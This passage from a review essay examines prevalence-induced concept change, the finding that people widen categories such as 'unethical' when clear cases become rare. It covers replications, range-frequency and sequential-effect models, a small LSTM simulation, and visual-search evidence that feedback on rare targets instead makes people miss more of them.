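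The coefficients can still differ sevenfold because the regression fits one curve to all 60 bodies. Most were so thin or so heavy that nearly everyone agreed about them. A few stray answers about very heavy bodies, which the changing group rarely saw, can tilt the fitted curve, and Clearer Thinking suspects this happened in its own data.

Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, however. Having too few participants widens an interval, but the repeat's interval lies entirely below the original's. If both intervals were accurate, the two studies would be measuring effects of different sizes. More probably, both are too narrow because the regression, like the 2018 analyses, handles differences between people poorly.

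Clearer Thinking published a reply from the original authors with its report. They agreed about the flaw but argued that the new data favoured their hypothesis after all. Their Bayesian reanalysis of the repeat put the probability that the interaction is positive at 87 per cent. This is nearly the same information as the original test gave, because any estimate above zero with a p-value of 0.255 gives a probability of about 87 per cent when there are no strong prior expectations. They also reported a Bayes factor (a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses account for the data) of 11.72 in favour of an interaction different from zero. That figure appears to be the wrong way round. With an estimate of 0.53, a standard error of about 0.46 and the very broad prior they chose, the ratio is about 11 in favour of *zero*. It isn't strong evidence for zero either, because a prior that allows for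 enormous effects makes the ratio favour zero when the estimated effect is modest.

The authors also pooled the two datasets and got a coefficient of 2.49, with an interval from 1.93 to 3.06. This is close to an average of the two estimates that gives most of the weight to the larger, earlier study, so if the original estimate was inflated, the pooled one is too.

The replication failed by the test both teams had agreed to use, but it is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because the test was poor. Clearer Thinking suggests raising the dividing line to 31.84, so that ambiguous bodies become more common as heavy ones disappear, and adding more bodies in the ambiguous range. Study 7 did not have this problem because participants kept seeing ambiguous proposals.

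In *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2024) had 164 young men judge men's bodies online. When muscular bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average bodies to be "nonmuscular". Their judgments of whether bodies were overweight showed no such change.

Albrecht and Spektor cite the studies of women and men as evidence that the effect occurs for women's bodies but not for men's. They argue that a response to bare statistics would not differ by sex, and that media stereotypes may therefore determine when a category widens. The result for muscularity doesn't fit their summary, since the men did shift. But it still partly supports their argument, because men judging men's bodies changed their standard for muscularity, a trait prized in men's magazines and films, and not their standard for weight. However, a study of 164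 men may have missed a small effect for weight, as the replication with 201 women seems to have done.

If Albrecht and Spektor are right about social context, results for coloured dots are a poor guide to moral thresholds. How far people widened "cruel" or "abhorrent" would depend on what their society had taught them to notice, so the same fall in atrocities could widen these categories in one society but not in another.

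### Masculine faces and invented characters

The remaining studies have no moral content, but each adds something that the 2018 experiments lacked. *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, an undated summary on the University of Denver's website, describes a study in which 300 people rated faces or objects for masculinity and femininity. Some saw only masculine examples, some only feminine ones, and some a mixture. People who saw only one kind rated those examples as less typical of that gender than people who saw the mixture did.

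Participants who had seen only masculine examples also rated neutral behaviours, in a separate task, as warmer and less dominant. This is the only hint in these studies that seeing a skewed set of examples can affect judgments of something else. If the same held for harm, people who rarely saw violence might become stricter about lies as well as about shoving. But this evidence is too weak to rely on, because the summary gives no coefficients or margins of error, and the study compared people who saw different sets from the start, whereas the 2018 experiments changed the mix partway through.

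In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2026 conference poster, Ammalainen and Eppinger examined why some people shift less than others. They asked 81 people to sort two kinds of fictional character, called Bouba and Kiki, and to rate their confidence in each answer. Half the characters were Boubas throughout for one group, while for the other, Boubas fell to 10 per cent after the first quarter of the session. People who had been more confident before the change less often called a Kiki a "Bouba" after it.

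Ammalainen and Eppinger preregistered their plan and reasonably suggest that confidence may keep a concept from shifting, since older adults tend to be both more confident and slower to shift. They also propose that confidence is part of how the effect comes about, but they measured confidence without manipulating it. Someone who is good at telling a Bouba from a Kiki will be confident at the start and accurate at the end, even if confidence itself has no effect.

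It is also unclear what the result predicts for ethical judgments. People can be very sure that cruelty is wrong but quite unsure whether the itching-plant study is cruel. Their confidence in the principle might not keep their judgment of a borderline case from shifting.

### How many teams have repeated the moral finding

The moral finding appears to have no independent replication. The one published repeat of the proposal task, by Devine and colleagues, had a member of the 2018 group on its team. It found the effect in younger adults but no clear effect in older ones, and like the original, it took place in a wealthy, English-speaking university setting. Nobody appears to have repeated the task with threatening faces.

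FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps a public list of studies that researchers would like to see repeated, and Lukas Röseler has nominated the 2018 paper. In March 2026 he wrote there that he had reproduced Study 1, the first of the dot experiments, very easily because the original team had documented it thoroughly. In this field, reproducing a study usually means getting the same results from the same data. But he added that a student he supervised had run the experiment again with online participants and failed to replicate the result, and that he was looking for partners for further attempts.

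He doesn't report in his note how many people the student tested or how closely their screens matched, and shades of blue vary a good deal between laptops. At least one outside attempt to replicate even the simplest version of the effect has failed, but a single unpublished failure does not outweigh the dot results from Harvard and Montreal.

The later literature is also less varied than its list of subjects suggests, because several of the studies share authors. Ben Eppinger co-wrote the study of ageing, both studies of body size and the poster on confidence, and Sean Devine co-wrote all of these except the poster. Among the studies in the table below, only the Leipzig study, which concerns illness, is a published positive result from a wholly separate team.

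| Study | Category | Sample | Result | Closeness to moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devine and colleagues, 2020 | Unethical research proposals | 60 younger and 60 older adults | Shift in younger adults; none clearly detected in older ones | The same moral task as in 2018 |
| Speerforck and colleagues, 2024 | Mental illness | 138 students | Small shift, p = 0.02, with a different best-fitting model | Related to harm, but involves no blame |
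| Devine and three colleagues, 2022 | Overweight women's bodies | 419 young women | Shift, coefficient 3.85 | Social judgment |
| Clearer Thinking, 2024 | Overweight women's bodies | 201 young women | Not significant, coefficient 0.53, with a flawed cutoff | Social judgment |
| Devine and colleagues, 2024 | Muscular and overweight men's bodies | 164 young men | Shift for muscularity, none for weight | Social judgment |
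| *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, undated | Masculine and feminine faces and objects | 300 people | Less stereotyped ratings after a lopsided set | Social judgment |
| Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026 | Invented characters | 81 people | Confident people made fewer false alarms | None |

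## What the models say is happening

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a threshold moves when clear cases become rare. According to range-frequency theory, people judge each case against the whole set of cases they have seen, so a mild case seems worse once most of the others are milder still. According to the sequential-effects account, each answer depends partly on the last few cases and answers, whether or not the mix is changing. Both explanations fit most of the laboratory results. They make different predictions about how long a lower threshold would last and how rare but extreme cases would affect it, and both differences matter for a rule that excludes values.

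### Position and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci published range-frequency theory in 1965, as a general account of how people sort things into categories. He proposed that a judgment is a compromise between two comparisons. A case has a *position* between the lowest and highest cases seen, and a *rank*, which is the share of the cases seen that it exceeds. Both run from 0 to 1, and a weight w determines how much each counts:

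judgment = w × position + (1 − w) × rank

Position is (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest), where x is the severity of the case.

For example, someone who earns £40,000 in an office where salaries run from £20,000 to £60,000 is halfway up the range. That person outranks nearly everyone if most colleagues earn £25,000, but outranks hardly anyone if most earn £55,000. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) varied other people's salaries and asked how satisfying a given salary would be.

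The following example uses invented numbers to show what the theory implies for harm. Severity runs from 0 to 100, position and rank count equally (w = 0.5), and a judge calls a case harmful when the judgment exceeds 0.5. Within each half of the scale, cases are equally common at every level of severity.

| Cases the judge sees | Threshold | Share of cases the judge calls harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 50 | 50% |
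| Only 6% above 50, reaching up to 100 | about 35 | 35% |
| None above 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Only 6% above 50, reaching up to 200 | about 42 | 21% |

A case of severity 40 has a position of 0.40. In the even mix it exceeds 40 per cent of the cases, so its rank is also 0.40, the judgment is 0.40, and the judge lets it pass. When only 6 per cent of cases lie above 50, its position is still 0.40, but it exceeds about 75 per cent of the cases. The average of position and rank is then 0.58, and the judge calls it harmful. The threshold is the severity at which this average is exactly 0.5. A case of severity x below 50 now has a rank of 0.94x ÷ 50, so we solve 0.5(x ÷ 100) + 0.5(0.94x ÷ 50) = 0.5, which gives x = 34.7.

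The judge uses the same formula and cutoff in every row, yet the totals would hide progress, as the review board's did. Between the first row and the second, cases above 50 fall from half of the total to 6 per cent, but the share the judge calls harmful falls only from 50 to 35 per cent. When the last severe cases disappear, that share rises back to 50 per cent, even though the cases are less harmful overall.

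Most of the drop from 35 to 25 happens when the last severe case disappears. If a single case at 100 remained among thousands below 50, the threshold would be about 33, because that one case would still stretch the range to 100. The 2018 experiments kept a few clear cases until the end, so they never reached this point. If range-frequency theory is right, eliminating severe harms completely would lower thresholds further than those experiments suggest.

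How much further depends on w. At w = 1, only position counts, so making severe cases rare has no effect as long as one remains. At w = 0, only rank counts, so the threshold is the median case (about 27 in the second row), and the judge calls half of all cases harmful however mild they become. This version is close to a related theory, decision by sampling, in which people compare a case with a handful of others that come to mind and count how many it exceeds.

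The formula also leaves out what people know from outside the series, such as what a student has learned from seeing blue things all their life. Someone who judged each case by a written definition, and ignored the other cases, wouldn't be using the formula.

### Rare cases that are more extreme

The severe cases in the last row of the table are as rare as those in the second row, but the threshold is higher because they are more extreme. Levari tested this idea in a 2022 *Cognition* paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. He made one category rarer while extending its range. According to Albrecht and Spektor, this reduced or eliminated the shift. Rarity therefore can't be the whole cause of the shift.

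In the illustration, doubling the range undoes only about half of the shift. To bring the threshold back to 50, the severe cases would have to reach about 833, but this figure depends heavily on the weight, w. If w were 0.8, a range up to 128 would be enough, and if w were below about 0.47, no case would be extreme enough. So if a moderate widening can eliminate the shift, people must give position a good deal of weight, and a few extreme cases could greatly limit how far a threshold moves.

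There is some similar evidence about harm itself. Brown University's list of Levari's publications includes a 2023 paper called *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*. Range-frequency theory would predict this narrowing after people encounter severe cases. The finding also suggests that a case can affect the comparison even if people only read about it, which matters for atrocities because most people know them from books and news reports. Unlike the series of dots from purple to blue, harm has no obvious upper end, so a historical atrocity might stretch a judge's range far beyond anything that still happens.

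### The last few cases and answers

In a 2018 preprint, Robert Wilson, a co-author of the ageing study by Devine and colleagues, proposed the model which that study later used to explain its age gap. It needs no memory of a whole set of cases. After several purple dots, an in-between dot looks bluer by contrast, and this works against people's habit of repeating their recent answers. Wilson combined the two tendencies in one equation for the log-odds of answering "blue":

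log-odds = β₀ + β_f × (current dot) + β_F × (recent dots) + β_C × (recent answers)

The first term is a person's general leaning towards "blue", and the second is the effect of the current dot. The last two terms are running totals of past dots and answers, in which older ones count less. The same equation applies to research proposals, with "unethical" in place of "blue".

When blue dots become rare, nearly all the recent dots are purple, so contrast pushes people towards calling an in-between dot "blue". Nearly all their recent answers are "not blue", so habit pushes them towards giving that answer again. The category widens only when contrast has the stronger effect. In an invented example, contrast adds 1.0 to the log-odds of answering "blue" and habit subtracts 0.4. Someone who used to call a shade blue half the time would now call it blue 65 per cent of the time. For someone with a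 stronger habit, which subtracts 0.8, the figure would be 55 per cent.

Wilson's best evidence is that these influences are present even when prevalence is fixed. He measured them in people's behaviour under that condition and used the measurements to predict how large the shift would be when prevalence fell. If he is right, the shift occurs because two ordinary influences that roughly cancel out in a balanced series no longer do so in a lopsided one, not because a falling number of blue dots sets off a special process.

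One result from the ageing study does not fit this account well. Devine and colleagues fitted Wilson's equation to every participant's dot judgments and found that recent answers influenced people who saw blue dots become rare more strongly than people who saw a stable mix (p < 0.0001). Random assignment should have given the two groups much the same habits to begin with. Either a lopsided series makes people rely more on their previous answers, or the fitted weights also reflect some influence that the equation leaves out. In both cases, the weights are not fixed traits, so weights measured in a stable series can't simply be applied to a changing one.

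Levari's experiment with extreme cases may help to distinguish the two accounts, because adding a few extreme cases changes a range much more than an average. In the illustration, the average severity is 50 in the even mix and 28 when only 6 per cent of cases lie above 50. If those few cases spread out to 200, the average rises only to 31. A threshold that followed the recent average would therefore reverse about a seventh of its fall, whereas the range-frequency threshold would reverse nearly half. If a modest widening of the range removed the whole shift, that would favour range-frequency theory. A very large widening would not distinguish the accounts, because cases that are extreme enough also raise the average.

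Estimates of proportions also suggest that people respond to more than an average. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports that people's estimates changed with the set of proportions they had been seeing. When most of the proportions were low, people gave higher estimates, which is ordinary contrast. When the proportions were more widely spread, over- and underestimation became more pronounced, in a way that would use the scale from 0 to 1 more evenly. Comparison with an average would not produce this second effect, because a set can become more spread out without its average changing. The study also shows context effects in a quantity more abstract than colour, which makes similar effects in moral judgments a little more plausible.

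For colour, it is hard to choose between the accounts by how well they fit the data. Mühlbauer's 2025 conference poster, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two experiments that replicated the shift in judgments of blue. Range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could both predict the size of the shift and its course over time. In criterion-setting theory, which Treisman and Williams proposed in 1984, a judge adjusts an internal cutoff slightly after each case. Like Wilson's equation, the theory includes one influence that works by contrast and another that favours repeating an answer.

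The accounts may be partly compatible. Range-frequency theory describes where a threshold settles for a given set of cases but explains little about how it gets there. Wilson's equation describes how answers change from one case to the next. A person who judged each case by its place in the range and ranking of the previous twenty would fit both descriptions fairly well.

### A small neural network

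If remembering recent cases is enough to widen a category, a simple computer model with a short memory might widen it too. Albrecht and Spektor tested this with a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. Their network was tiny, with only one unit in its hidden layer.

The network received sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1 and learned to classify the last number as lower or upper. A formula assigned the training labels, with a 12 per cent chance of the upper label at 0.4, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 88 per cent at 0.6. In the main version, the network trained on 500 cases from an even mix and 500 in which nine tenths of the numbers came from the lower half. Albrecht and Spektor then tested it on a new lopsided set without correcting its answers.

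The network found only 61 per cent of the cases with the upper label, the rare category, and 99 per cent of those it picked were correct. The Harvard students had put too many cases in that category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network shifted in the opposite direction from people, towards the common category. They got similar results with larger networks, longer sequences and other training mixes.

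The paper's figures support a more modest conclusion, that the network's threshold hardly moved. Because the labels involve chance, about 7 per cent of the numbers below 0.5 should get the upper label. In a lopsided set of 999 cases, about 62 upper labels should come from below 0.5 and another 93 from above it, for a total of 155. The paper reports 161. (It also says the true category depends only on whether the number is at least 0.5, but then there would be about 100 such cases.) A judge with a fixed threshold at 0.5 would miss the 62 and find 93 out of 155, or 60 per cent, which is almost exactly the network's score.

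The network put about 99 cases in the upper category, which also fits this reading, since about 100 of the numbers should have been above 0.5. A steady judge would have been wrong about roughly seven of them and the network was wrong about only one, so its threshold may have risen slightly, but there is little sign of a large shift in either direction.

The training did not reward the network for shifting. Albrecht and Spektor regard such networks as conceptually close to range-frequency theory, since both take account of earlier cases. But each label depended only on the last number in the sequence, so the best strategy was to ignore the four before it. A network that judged cases by their rank among recent ones would have made more errors, and training would have corrected it. People in the 2018 experiments had learned the word "blue" long before, and nobody corrected them during the session.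 When Lyu and colleagues corrected people after every dot, the shift reversed.

The simulation shows that a memory for recent cases does not by itself widen a category. It can't show that people need socially learned expectations to widen one, which is one possibility Albrecht and Spektor raise. They acknowledge that other networks or other training might produce the effect. A fairer test would first teach a network a category, then have it classify a changing series of cases without labels and check whether its earlier training had led it to compare cases with one another.

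### Whether the concept moves or only the word

The experiments recorded only which key people pressed, so they can't show whether a proposal had come to seem worse or people had begun to use "reject" for smaller wrongs. The results therefore don't confirm that the concept itself changed, as the name "prevalence-induced concept change" suggests.

In everyday speech, people often change how they label something without changing what they believe about it. A person can call a mouse large and an elephant small without believing the mouse is bigger, because "large" means large for its kind. Perhaps "unethical" came to mean something like "unethical for this pile of proposals", so the students changed how they used the word while their view of each experiment stayed the same.

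To find out, researchers can ask a question that doesn't use the label. Mühlbauer did this with triplet embedding, in which people compare colours in threes and say which are more alike, and a program places the colours on a map so that the distances match the answers. One group saw equal numbers of colours from two categories, and the other saw 90 per cent from one category. The distances on the two groups' maps differed. Nobody had to decide what counted as blue, so a change in how people used the word can't easily explain the result.

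One explanation, from range-frequency theory, is that a small step on a scale feels larger where cases are crowded together, because it passes more of them. In the illustration, judgments of cases at severity 20 and 30 differ by 0.10 when the mix is even, as do judgments of cases at 70 and 80. When severe cases are rare, the first difference grows to 0.14 and the second shrinks to 0.06. If moral judgment works this way, people who seldom encounter severe harm would draw finer distinctions among mild harms and coarser ones among severe harms. A judge evaluating abhorrent values might then become worse at telling the terrible from the merely bad, which would be a different problem from a lower threshold for harm.

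The result for colour is weaker evidence about morality, because the eye adapts to what it has been looking at and nothing comparable happens when someone reads a proposal about a plant that causes itching. Researchers could easily design a moral version of the test by giving people three proposals and asking which two are closest in how wrong they are, but nobody appears to have tried this.

In research on sequences of judgments, Jones, Love and Maddox make a related distinction between the effects of recent events on decisions and on perception. When people guess which of two outcomes will come next, for example, they favour whichever answer was right last time. That is an effect on the decision, since there is nothing to perceive differently. The two recent influences in Wilson's equation could include both kinds, with contrast changing how a dot looks and habit changing which key people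 press. But the equation would fit equally well if contrast acted on the decision alone, which could happen if people feel that a "blue" is due after a long run of "not blue".

If judges change how they use a label, someone whose values are up for exclusion can lose their share even if the judges dislike those values no more than before. Whether the judges' dislike has also grown matters more for how the change could be corrected. Judges who had only changed their use of a word might accept a correction once they were shown two cases side by side. If the milder values had come to seem worse to them, they might defend the stricter standard as an improvement.

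### How long a lower threshold would last

Wilson's account implies that any one case or answer influences later judgments only briefly. Among the younger adults Devine and colleagues tested, the average decay rate for past answers was 0.45, so each further answer cut an earlier one's influence by more than half. After five more answers, about 2 per cent of it remained. Among older adults, the average rate was 0.51, and about 3 per cent remained. Past cases have their own decay rate and may matter for longer, but their influence fades in the same way. Under this account, a judge's threshold could stay low for years if the judge kept seeing mild cases, but it would recover soon after serious cases became as common as before.

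It is unclear whether the fading depends on the number of cases or on the time between them. If it depends on time, a court that decides one case a month would be well protected. But Devine and colleagues point out that their older participants may have been slower because they were trying harder to be accurate. If so, the protection would come from effort, and a careless court would not have it even if it rarely heard cases.

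Wilson has also suggested that the shift may be a form of implicit learning, in which people pick up what a series is like without trying to. What they learn this way could last longer than a run of recent cases. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about images of skin lesions, provides some evidence of carry-over. The prevalence of disease in one block of images continued to affect decisions in the next. But blocks in an experiment are much closer together than a judge's cases, and a social problem might take decades to disappear.

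Range-frequency theory gives no fixed answer, because its formula doesn't specify which cases belong in the comparison. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 cases from the even mix and then 1,000 of which only 6 per cent lie above 50. If only the latest 1,000 count, the threshold is 35. If all 2,000 count equally, it is 41, and it falls to 36 only after 9,000 cases from the milder mix. A long memory therefore slows both the fall and the recovery, so a threshold that fell over decades might take decades to rise again. Albrecht and Spektor also consider it an open question whether such comparisons permanently restructure a category or affect judgment only while the context lasts.

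A judge's memory of serious cases keeps only that judge's threshold high. A judge who remembers a case at 100 keeps a threshold of at least 33, however long ago the case was. A successor who has seen nothing above 50, and who doesn't count cases they have only read about, starts at 25. The institution's threshold would therefore fall on the day the successor took over, even though neither judge had changed their mind.

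An experiment could test whether people compare each case with only the last few or with everything they have seen in the session. People would judge 200 cases from an even mix, then 600 from a mix in which severe cases are rare, and then more from the even mix. If only the last few cases matter, their threshold should be back near 50 within a few dozen cases of the even mix's return. If the whole session matters, and the numbers in the illustration hold, the threshold should still be about 40 after 200 cases.

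## When rarity makes people miss harms instead

Airport security officers almost never see a gun in the X-ray images of bags they check. Research on this kind of work usually finds that people miss or reject more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. This is the opposite of widening a category, which would lead officers to mistake harmless items such as hairdryers and umbrellas for guns. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated baggage images for guns and knives, and missed considerably more of them when 2 per cent of bags contained one than when half did.

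Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. People do even worse with very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

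If judges of abhorrent values behaved like these players, they would overlook the few atrocities that remained as atrocities became rare. This is the opposite of the fear about the future, which is that they would start condemning milder conduct.

### Two ways to miss a gun

Suppose an officer takes a test with 200 bags, 100 of which contain a gun. She finds 90 guns and opens 20 harmless bags. A year later she takes the same test and finds only 70 guns. She may have become worse at telling guns from harmless objects, in which case she will probably open more harmless bags too, say 40. Or she may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before she opens a bag, in which case she will open fewer harmless bags, say 5.

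Psychologists use *sensitivity* to mean a judge's ability to tell targets from everything else, and *criterion* to mean the threshold that sets how readily the judge says yes. They separate the two by counting *misses*, which are targets the judge passes over, and *false alarms*, which are harmless cases the judge calls targets. If misses rise while false alarms fall, the threshold has probably risen, but if both rise, sensitivity has fallen.

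Rarity mainly affects people's threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they miss some targets they never look at. A change in threshold could matter a great deal for moral judgments, but incomplete searching probably matters little, because someone judging a single dot or a short research proposal has nothing to search through.

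### The same dots with and without feedback

Lyu's team included Levari and Jeremy Wolfe, a leading researcher on the low-prevalence effect. The team suspected that feedback explained why this effect was the opposite of prevalence-induced concept change. Participants in the 2018 experiments got no feedback, whereas those in many search experiments learn after every image whether they were right.

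Lyu and colleagues ran a version of the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, each of whom judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both sets, 50 per cent of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only 10 per cent of the remaining 400 did, and participants were not told about the drop.

Blue has no objective boundary, so the team had to set one. They split the hundred shades down the middle and treated "blue" as the correct answer for the 50 on one side. Two shades just either side of the line look almost identical, but a participant who called both blue would get one of them wrong.

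When blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback called more of the in-between shades blue, as in the 2018 study. When the same people got feedback, they called fewer dots blue across the whole range of shades. Their ability to tell the shades apart barely changed in either condition, so their threshold for calling a dot blue had moved. In a pilot study, feedback narrowed the category "blue" by twice as much as it widened without feedback (1.2 versus 0.6 standard deviations).

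The narrowing also affected clear cases. When blue dots were rare and people had feedback, they sometimes said that even the bluest dots weren't blue. Someone who judged harm this way would sometimes miss a clear atrocity, which is much worse than being lenient about a doubtful case.

The team repeated the experiment with 48 people and a series of shapes that ran from very bumpy ("Kiki") to very rounded ("Bouba"). Feedback again narrowed the rare category, Bouba. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not yet done the version with feedback. Those who had just finished that version kept their high threshold. The carry-over was weaker with dots, where people who began with feedback started the next set with a higher threshold but still lowered it when blue dots became rare. Further experiments varied the colours, the texture and the way people answered, and none of these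 changes reversed the direction of the shift.

### Tracking answers and tracking errors

Lyu and colleagues propose that the two groups of judges pay attention to different things. Without feedback, people can only keep track of their own answers. When blue dots become rare, they notice they keep pressing "not blue", suspect they have become too strict, and call some doubtful dots blue to compensate.

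People who get feedback can track their errors. Suppose someone misjudges a tenth of the dots from each half of the range. In the first 200 dots, they make 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Only 40 of the last 400 dots come from the blue half, so the same error rates produce 4 misses and 36 false alarms. Nine in ten of the corrections are now for wrongly saying "blue", so the natural response is to say it less often.

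The explanation for narrowing is convincing because the arithmetic holds for any judge who makes both kinds of error. The explanation for widening is more doubtful. It assumes that a run of "not blue" answers pushes people towards "blue", whereas in Wilson's equation habit pushes them towards another "not blue". It also implies that people have no reason to distrust such a run if they know blue dots are becoming rare, yet the Harvard students who got a warning still widened the category. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may adjust badly even when they know targets might be rare.

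Telling people exactly how rare targets are may work better than a vague warning. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew the exact proportion of cancerous cells before each block and got no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones, a higher rate than when cancerous cells were common. Knowing how rare targets are can therefore narrow a category without feedback. Feedback may work largely by teaching people how rare the targets are.

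### How much the search studies establish

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 40 to 60 per cent of trials had a target with one in which 1 to 30 per cent did. On average, people's thresholds for reporting a target were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95 per cent interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect for psychology. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change.

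The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. The interval for that difference runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the effect of feedback might be negligible or as large as the average shift itself. Laboratories that give feedback may also differ in other ways. The team ran 24 such regressions and two were significant, when about one would be by chance. But the team had set out to test the effect of feedback, and the result agrees with experiments that varied feedback deliberately. The other significant result was that the shift was about half a standard deviation larger for every additional ten percentage points that prevalence dropped.

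The average of 1.80 may well be too high. Less precise studies reported larger shifts, as one would expect if small studies with weak results tended to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between studies are a more likely explanation. They add that they expect future results to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, a range entirely below zero. But they calculated that range from published studies, so any bias in those studies affects it too. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. Still, the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, since so many teams have found it with letters, luggage and medical images.

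Most institutions learn about their errors, if at all, from something like an annual report rather than one at a time. Caruso and colleagues looked for studies that gave people a summary after each block of trials and found six estimates, all from one publication. These showed no reliable difference from giving no feedback (0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.55). Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback may need to be immediate, but this is too little evidence to show whether a periodic tally of errors would change people's thresholds.

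### Blood cells and road hazards

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested a medical decision rather than judgements of dots or letters in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. They asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from half to 20 per cent. With feedback, both groups raised their thresholds for calling a cell a blast, but the professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. The averages in most groups moved slightly towards a wider definition of blast cells, but each order of conditions had only 9 to 13 people per group, too few to detect a modest shift.

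A raised threshold need not come back down when prevalence recovers. Twelve novices and twelve professionals did the version with feedback first, so they had high thresholds by the time it ended. The feedback then stopped, and blast cells went back to being half of the images. Over the next 120 images, these people's thresholds did not come back down. This is hard to reconcile with the quick fading in Wilson's equation, unless what people learn from feedback lasts longer than the effect of recent cases. The whole experiment took about an hour, so it can't show what would happen over years.

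Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether each one contained a hazard. Each of the main experiments had sixteen drivers. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and in 4 per cent in the other. With feedback after every clip, drivers missed 18.2 per cent of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7 per cent when they were rare. Their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent.

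These drivers missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but they made fewer errors overall. In that session, 20 of the 500 clips contained a hazard. With the error rates from the other session, a driver would have missed about 4 hazards and raised about 41 false alarms, for a total of 45 errors. With the higher threshold, the average driver missed about 8 hazards and raised about 7 false alarms, for a total of 15. The drivers were right to raise their thresholds if all errors count equally, but on a real road, hitting a child is far worse than braking unnecessarily.

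Drivers in another group, who did not learn whether each answer was right, missed 26.6 per cent of rare hazards and 23.6 per cent of common ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, still found narrowing in this group when they analysed the same answers using ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). When hazards became rare, the score at which drivers said "hazard" half the time rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without it. Removing feedback therefore reduced the narrowing by more than half, and there was no sign of widening.

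However, Kosovicheva and colleagues had told the drivers in the second group that hazards would be relatively rare, and had shown them their overall accuracy every 60 clips. Either could have kept their thresholds for reporting a hazard high. Song and Wolfe suggest that the variety of road scenes may also have kept the drivers from widening their idea of a hazard.

With full feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe worry that as roads become safer, drivers will be more likely to miss the hazards that remain. Levari and colleagues had the opposite worry about social problems, that people would count more things as problems as real ones became rarer.

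Warning people does not seem to help much. In a further experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the drivers about the low-prevalence effect and urged them to look out for rare hazards, but this had no clear effect. With both groups combined, drivers missed 57 per cent of hazards when 1 per cent of clips contained one, compared with 37 per cent when 10 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

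In one search task, people who got no feedback showed something like widening. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 80 per cent of trials in some blocks and 20 per cent in others. The 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who got no feedback missed about the same share whether Ts were rare or common, but raised more false alarms when Ts were rare.

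| What people judged | Threshold with feedback, when targets were rare | Threshold without feedback, when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | Higher | Lower |
| Rounded shapes | Higher | Lower, unless people had done the feedback version first |
| Letters | Higher (more misses) | Apparently lower (more false alarms) |
| Skin lesions | Higher | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Blood cells | Higher | No significant change |
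| Road hazards | Higher | Higher, but by less than half as much |

The skin-lesion result comes from *How one block of trials influences the next*. Jeremy Wolfe is an author of every experiment in the table except the letter search, so the evidence is less independent than six tasks might suggest. Feedback narrowed the category in all six tasks, but without feedback the outcome depended on the task.

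Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that whether rarity makes people widen a category or miss cases may depend on how clear the right answer is. Almost everyone agrees on what a T is, but people can reasonably differ over what counts as blue or unethical, and blood cells fall somewhere in between. Lyu and colleagues think widening is most reliable where the standard is least clear, though they note that nobody has tested this systematically. Cox's result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because people raised more false alarms about a letter whose shape is not in dispute.

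### What could count as feedback on a moral judgment

None of these experiments gave people feedback on a moral judgment, so we can only infer how the results apply to an exclusion criterion. "Abhorrent" has no agreed boundary, and nobody tells people the correct answer. If clarity is what matters, we would expect people to apply the word more widely as clear cases become rare, as they did with "unethical" in the 2018 study. An institution might try to prevent this by giving feedback, but it would need a source of right answers.

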